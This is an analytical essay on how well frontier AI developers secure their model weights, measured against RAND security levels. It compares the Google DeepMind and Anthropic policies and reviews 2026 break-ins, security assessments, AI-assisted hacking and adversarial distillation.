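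METR wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* as a sample for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the third draft of the EU Code. It would commit the developer to security "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals" and to SL4 or more for models that can largely automate AI research. No company had adopted it as policy, and METR stated that it did not represent its own view of an ideal framework, so it does not show that SL3 survived as a general standard.

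METR later rewrote the sample to fit the final Code. The August 2025 version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) requires SL3 before a developer builds a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, and no longer as a general minimum. In November, METR added that it did not believe the sample would reduce risks to acceptable levels and would not recommend it in the absence of regulation.

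### A minimum for every model or a level for each capability

A universal SL2 minimum would apply to every frontier model, whatever its capabilities. Google DeepMind recommends SL2 only when a model gains a particular dangerous capability. A universal minimum would make three of the five recommendations in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework redundant, because every frontier model would already be at SL2.

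Companies tie security to capability mainly to keep safeguards proportionate to risk. Anthropic argues that this lets it concentrate its strictest measures on the most dangerous models "without unnecessarily hindering progress." It also doubts that anyone can predict the right measures for models far beyond today's. Google DeepMind adds that strict security hinders innovation and brings little benefit when similar models are available with weaker protection. These are good reasons not to require SL4 for every model, but much weaker reasons not to require SL2, which costs far less.

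One argument for a universal minimum is that a company can find out that a model has crossed a threshold only by testing it, and by then the weights exist. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic fully assesses a model when it is notably more capable than the last one assessed this way, or when six months of improvements have accumulated, and aims to finish within about a month. Google DeepMind sets its tests to give an early warning, and Anthropic leaves a margin for error, but either could miss a crossed threshold. A universal minimum would at least protect the weights against weaker attackers until the company found out.

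A stolen model can also become more dangerous after the theft. Anthropic's margin allows for the possibility that someone steals a model in the months after testing, then improves it until it crosses a threshold. If the developer strengthened its security at that point, the stolen copy would still be out of its control.

Security also takes time to build. A company that waits for a dangerous capability before starting on SL2 may have to stop work on the model or leave it poorly protected. Google DeepMind makes the same point about the stronger measures it thinks the field will need.

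The two approaches are compatible, and Anthropic used both, with ASL-2 for all its models and ASL-3 for the more dangerous ones. Microsoft has a baseline that applies before a model reaches high risk. Google DeepMind writes that it applies security throughout a model's life and that its protection may commonly exceed the levels it recommends. Its security may well be above SL2 for every model. But its framework ties the recommended level to capability, so outsiders have no RAND level to hold it to for a model that has not reached a threshold.

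## Whether the minimum is met and whether it is enough, 2026

### New policies at Google and Anthropic

In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) raised its recommendation above SL2, to "Security Level 2+", for models that give serious help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. The recommendations for models that speed up or fully automate AI research stayed at SL3 and SL4.

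SL2+ starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors." According to Google, these may include:

- teams dedicated to insider risk
- background and identity checks for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- sandboxes, or sealed-off environments, for processing untrusted inputs
- tests by teams that imitate well-resourced attackers
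- active searches for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour

RAND already lists round-the-clock response under SL2, while insider programs and advanced testing start at SL3. SL2+ is therefore roughly SL2 plus some SL3 measures. These measures are only examples, so the selection isn't fixed, and the company still follows RAND's goals rather than its benchmarks.

The additions address SL2's main weakness, its lack of protection against insiders, but mostly by vetting and watching people. Google doesn't mention measures against "unilateral access," which keep one employee from getting at the weights alone, until SL3. If background checks raised the confidence in each of Nevo's 50 employees from 98 to 99.5 percent, the chance of a leak would fall from 64 to 22 percent, which is a big improvement but still a high risk for a company's most valuable asset.

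Google's reasoning about CBRN weapons doesn't quite fit the new level. Google argues that the people who would gain most from a model that could help with such weapons are unlikely to threaten the weights "at the level of OC3 groups." But OC3 is RAND's class for crime syndicates and insiders, the same attackers the additions in SL2+ are meant to address. The company apparently wants some protection against them without aiming to stop them reliably, as SL3 does.

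Version 3.1 still doesn't set a security level for every model. If a model has reached none of the thresholds, Google considers it an acceptable risk and sets no security condition. Version 3.1 also introduces "tracked capability levels" for dangers that are significant but not severe, and recommends no particular security level for those.

Google also kept the clause that lets it accept less than the recommended security if "other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles" are no better protected. The clause applies at every threshold with a recommended level, including the two for AI research, so the security the policy requires in practice still depends partly on how well Google's competitors protect their models.

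Anthropic also made its policy depend more on the rest of the industry. In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026 and since updated to version 3.4, Anthropic asks all developers to take precautions against opportunistic theft at the first capability threshold, an aim close to that of SL2. At higher thresholds it asks for roughly SL4, but it will not promise to reach that level alone. Google likewise stresses that "the frontier AI field as a whole" must take on SL4.

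### Thefts and break-ins so far

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights, not counting leaks by people who already had copies, as with LLaMA and a Mistral model. The best-known incidents of 2026 involved access to a model or to a company's systems, with no reported theft of weights.

In April 2026, an unauthorized group got into Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had released only to selected organizations. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of AI companies' internal models, the group got in on the day of the limited release, using access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. The essay also mentions that in 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology.

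In the Mythos case, as in the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, the weak point was an outsider with legitimate access. SL2 requires a company to review its suppliers' security, so it covers this kind of problem in principle. However, people who can use a model through a contractor's account can't necessarily copy its weights, and Anthropic could presumably close the account.

The absence of a confirmed theft is only partly reassuring. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer without good logs might never notice. A developer that did notice might not announce it, and a foreign intelligence service would have every reason to keep it secret. In 2024, RAND's experts knew of real attacks that had never become public.

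There is also little public evidence about how many developers meet SL1 and SL2. In a July 2026 report about protecting research ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers may already use the measures at the lower levels, but they did not base this on an audit. Some developers had not made any public commitments by the end of 2025.

### The assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic

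The most specific evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that both companies remained highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relates that two people familiar with the matter put both at or just below SL3. A company at that level can keep out crime syndicates and other groups without state backing, but it can't reliably stop skilled government hackers.

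Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the National Security Council and has examined how well the two developers protect themselves, told the newspaper they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3." Rosen said this level was well below what a company needs to defend against a state as capable as China, and added, "we have been warning about this for years." Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about risk and what they spend on security. Neuberger said they could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to."

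Anthropic disputed this description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the Financial Times report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

As an outside assessor, RAND may have missed controls that Anthropic does not publicize, or credited the company with controls that work badly in practice. An outsider would find some SL2 measures especially hard to check, such as whether anyone can edit the access logs or whether engineers keep stray copies of the weights.

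Still, Anthropic had conceded much of the point in August. In a risk report that month, according to Faisal, it wrote that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025. It called sophisticated insiders, and states that attack with a chain of previously unknown software flaws, "out of scope" for its safeguards. It added that no frontier developer met that standard, and that it was investing heavily to meet it.

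The exclusion of insider threats largely explains the rating. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard already had this gap in 2025. A company with this gap falls short of SL3 even if it keeps out every criminal group.

Each of RAND's levels includes everything below it, so a company at or just below SL3 should have SL2 in place. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the security of frontier companies in general at broadly SL3. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore probably meet the minimum, but nobody has published a check of the two companies against the 66 measures on RAND's first two lists, and a company with strong security overall can still have the kind of blind spot that SL2 is supposed to remove.

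The assessments don't cover other developers. They don't test xAI's statement that its security already suffices against a motivated non-state actor, for example, or show whether companies without a published policy have even basic security. OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to be typical, since they have large security teams and a lot to lose.

The rating also matters for Google's policy, which recommends SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI research. If Google's two main competitors are slightly below SL3, the policy's clause about comparable models could allow Google to accept the same level of security for such a model.

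### Why the companies have not gone further

A major drawback of going beyond SL2 is lost speed. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) summarizes Rosen's suggestions, which are to isolate systems from outside networks, control suppliers more strictly and restrict what employees can reach. All three could slow model development, whereas hardware keys and software updates barely affect a researcher's day. Rosen also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and specialized expertise, which a company can't buy.

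Anthropic had already given up some speed, partly for security, a few days before the report. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to "improve the security guarding its model weights" and to improve the model's alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision. He might extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

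Six weeks is enough time to fix particular weaknesses, but RAND estimated that some of the defenses against the strongest states would take about five years. Work on those defenses has begun, and a standard for SL5 came out in May 2026. By the end of the year, the public argument about the leading developers was mostly about SL3 and above.

### What AI tools do for weak attackers

SL1 and SL2 could also become inadequate if weak attackers get stronger, even if developers change nothing. RAND's scores describe what amateurs and opportunistic professionals could do in 2024, and AI models have since become much better at hacking.

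In September 2026, three people from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of one of Anthropic's Claude models, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). The break-in was part of a bug-hunting program, as Rao (2026) notes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. The team was closer in size to the one capable person of RAND's OC2 than to the ten experienced professionals of OC3.

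The case doesn't show that an OC2 attacker can now defeat a company near SL3. The three were professionals, and breaking into some of a company's systems is not the same as reaching its weights. The public also hears about the team that succeeded and not about those that failed. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws are an SL2 measure, so the case is partly an example of SL2 working as intended.

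Other evidence supports the same conclusion, although none of it measures the effect on RAND's scale. The Financial Times' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI model tests limits of global cyber defences* reports that AI tools have given amateurs cheap ways to write harmful software and helped professional criminals automate their work. Rescorla's *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) judges that existing models can mount sophisticated cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes attackers who used Claude to work at a scale usually associated with states, with little human effort. Those attackers were engaged in espionage and probably weren't amateurs, so the case is better evidence that AI saves labor than that it replaces skill.

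Developers can restrict their own models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but not their competitors' models. In June 2026, security researchers said that a new model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, matched the latest American models at finding software flaws, according to OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*. The Zhipu model still lagged behind in other tasks. Competing models with similar abilities could weaken the case for security under Google's policy, which allows a lower security level when publicly available models with weaker protection can do much the same.

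RAND defines SL2 as the ability to stop opportunistic professionals. If those attackers become more capable, the goal stays the same, but a company needs more measures to meet it, including some that RAND listed under SL3. The 2024 list has no defenses below SL3 for 14 of the 38 attack vectors, so a company could complete every SL2 measure on it and still not meet RAND's definition of SL2.

AI is unlikely to move all fourteen. One of them is bribery, and a chatbot doesn't let a hacker with $10,000 offer an engineer a bigger bribe. AI is most likely to move attacks that mainly require technical skill and patience. The most obvious is finding unknown software flaws, which RAND did not include among the seven attack vectors it expected to change very rapidly. SL2 already has some defenses against such flaws, but RAND chose them for attackers with at most a 40 percent chance of finding and using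 one.

Some SL2 measures will age better than others. Hardware keys still work however convincing a fake email is. Training employees to recognize such emails probably helps less when a model can write them without mistakes. The deadlines for software updates, 7 days for personal devices and 21 for production systems, look weakest. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, told the Financial Times that someone could use Mythos to exploit flaws automatically and so fast that most organizations "would not be able to patch things in time."

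Automation also increases the number of attempts. In the earlier invented example, 200 amateur attempts with a 0.01 percent chance each gave a 2 percent chance that at least one would succeed. If AI tools allowed ten times as many attempts and made each one ten times as likely to work, that chance would rise to 86 percent, about the same as before the company improved its security. The real factors are unknown, and defenders can use the same tools to find and fix their flaws first. But a developer that met SL2 in 2024 and has changed nothing since is probably less secure now than it was then.

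### Copying a model without its weights

A competitor may not need to steal a model's weights to imitate it. In adversarial distillation, the competitor sends the model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. RAND listed this kind of imitation among its attack vectors in 2024, and by June 2026 it had become common. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have documented and named several Chinese organizations that do it at scale, and Google has described similar activity without naming anyone.

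An attacker can work through the developer's ordinary service, often with a false identity or from a country where the developer doesn't offer it. CNAS points out that this gets around the insider-threat programs and cybersecurity that companies have paid for to protect their weights. Better encryption or fewer copies of the weights would not help, so the developer has to recognize suspicious customers.

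Distillation produces only an imitation of the model, so weight security still matters. Someone who steals the weights immediately gets everything the model can do, while an imitator has to pay for training and gets only what the model's answers reveal. A developer can also cut off an imitator partway through, but it can't recall stolen weights. As imitations improve, however, a thief gains less by stealing the weights, and SL2 protects less of a frontier model's value.
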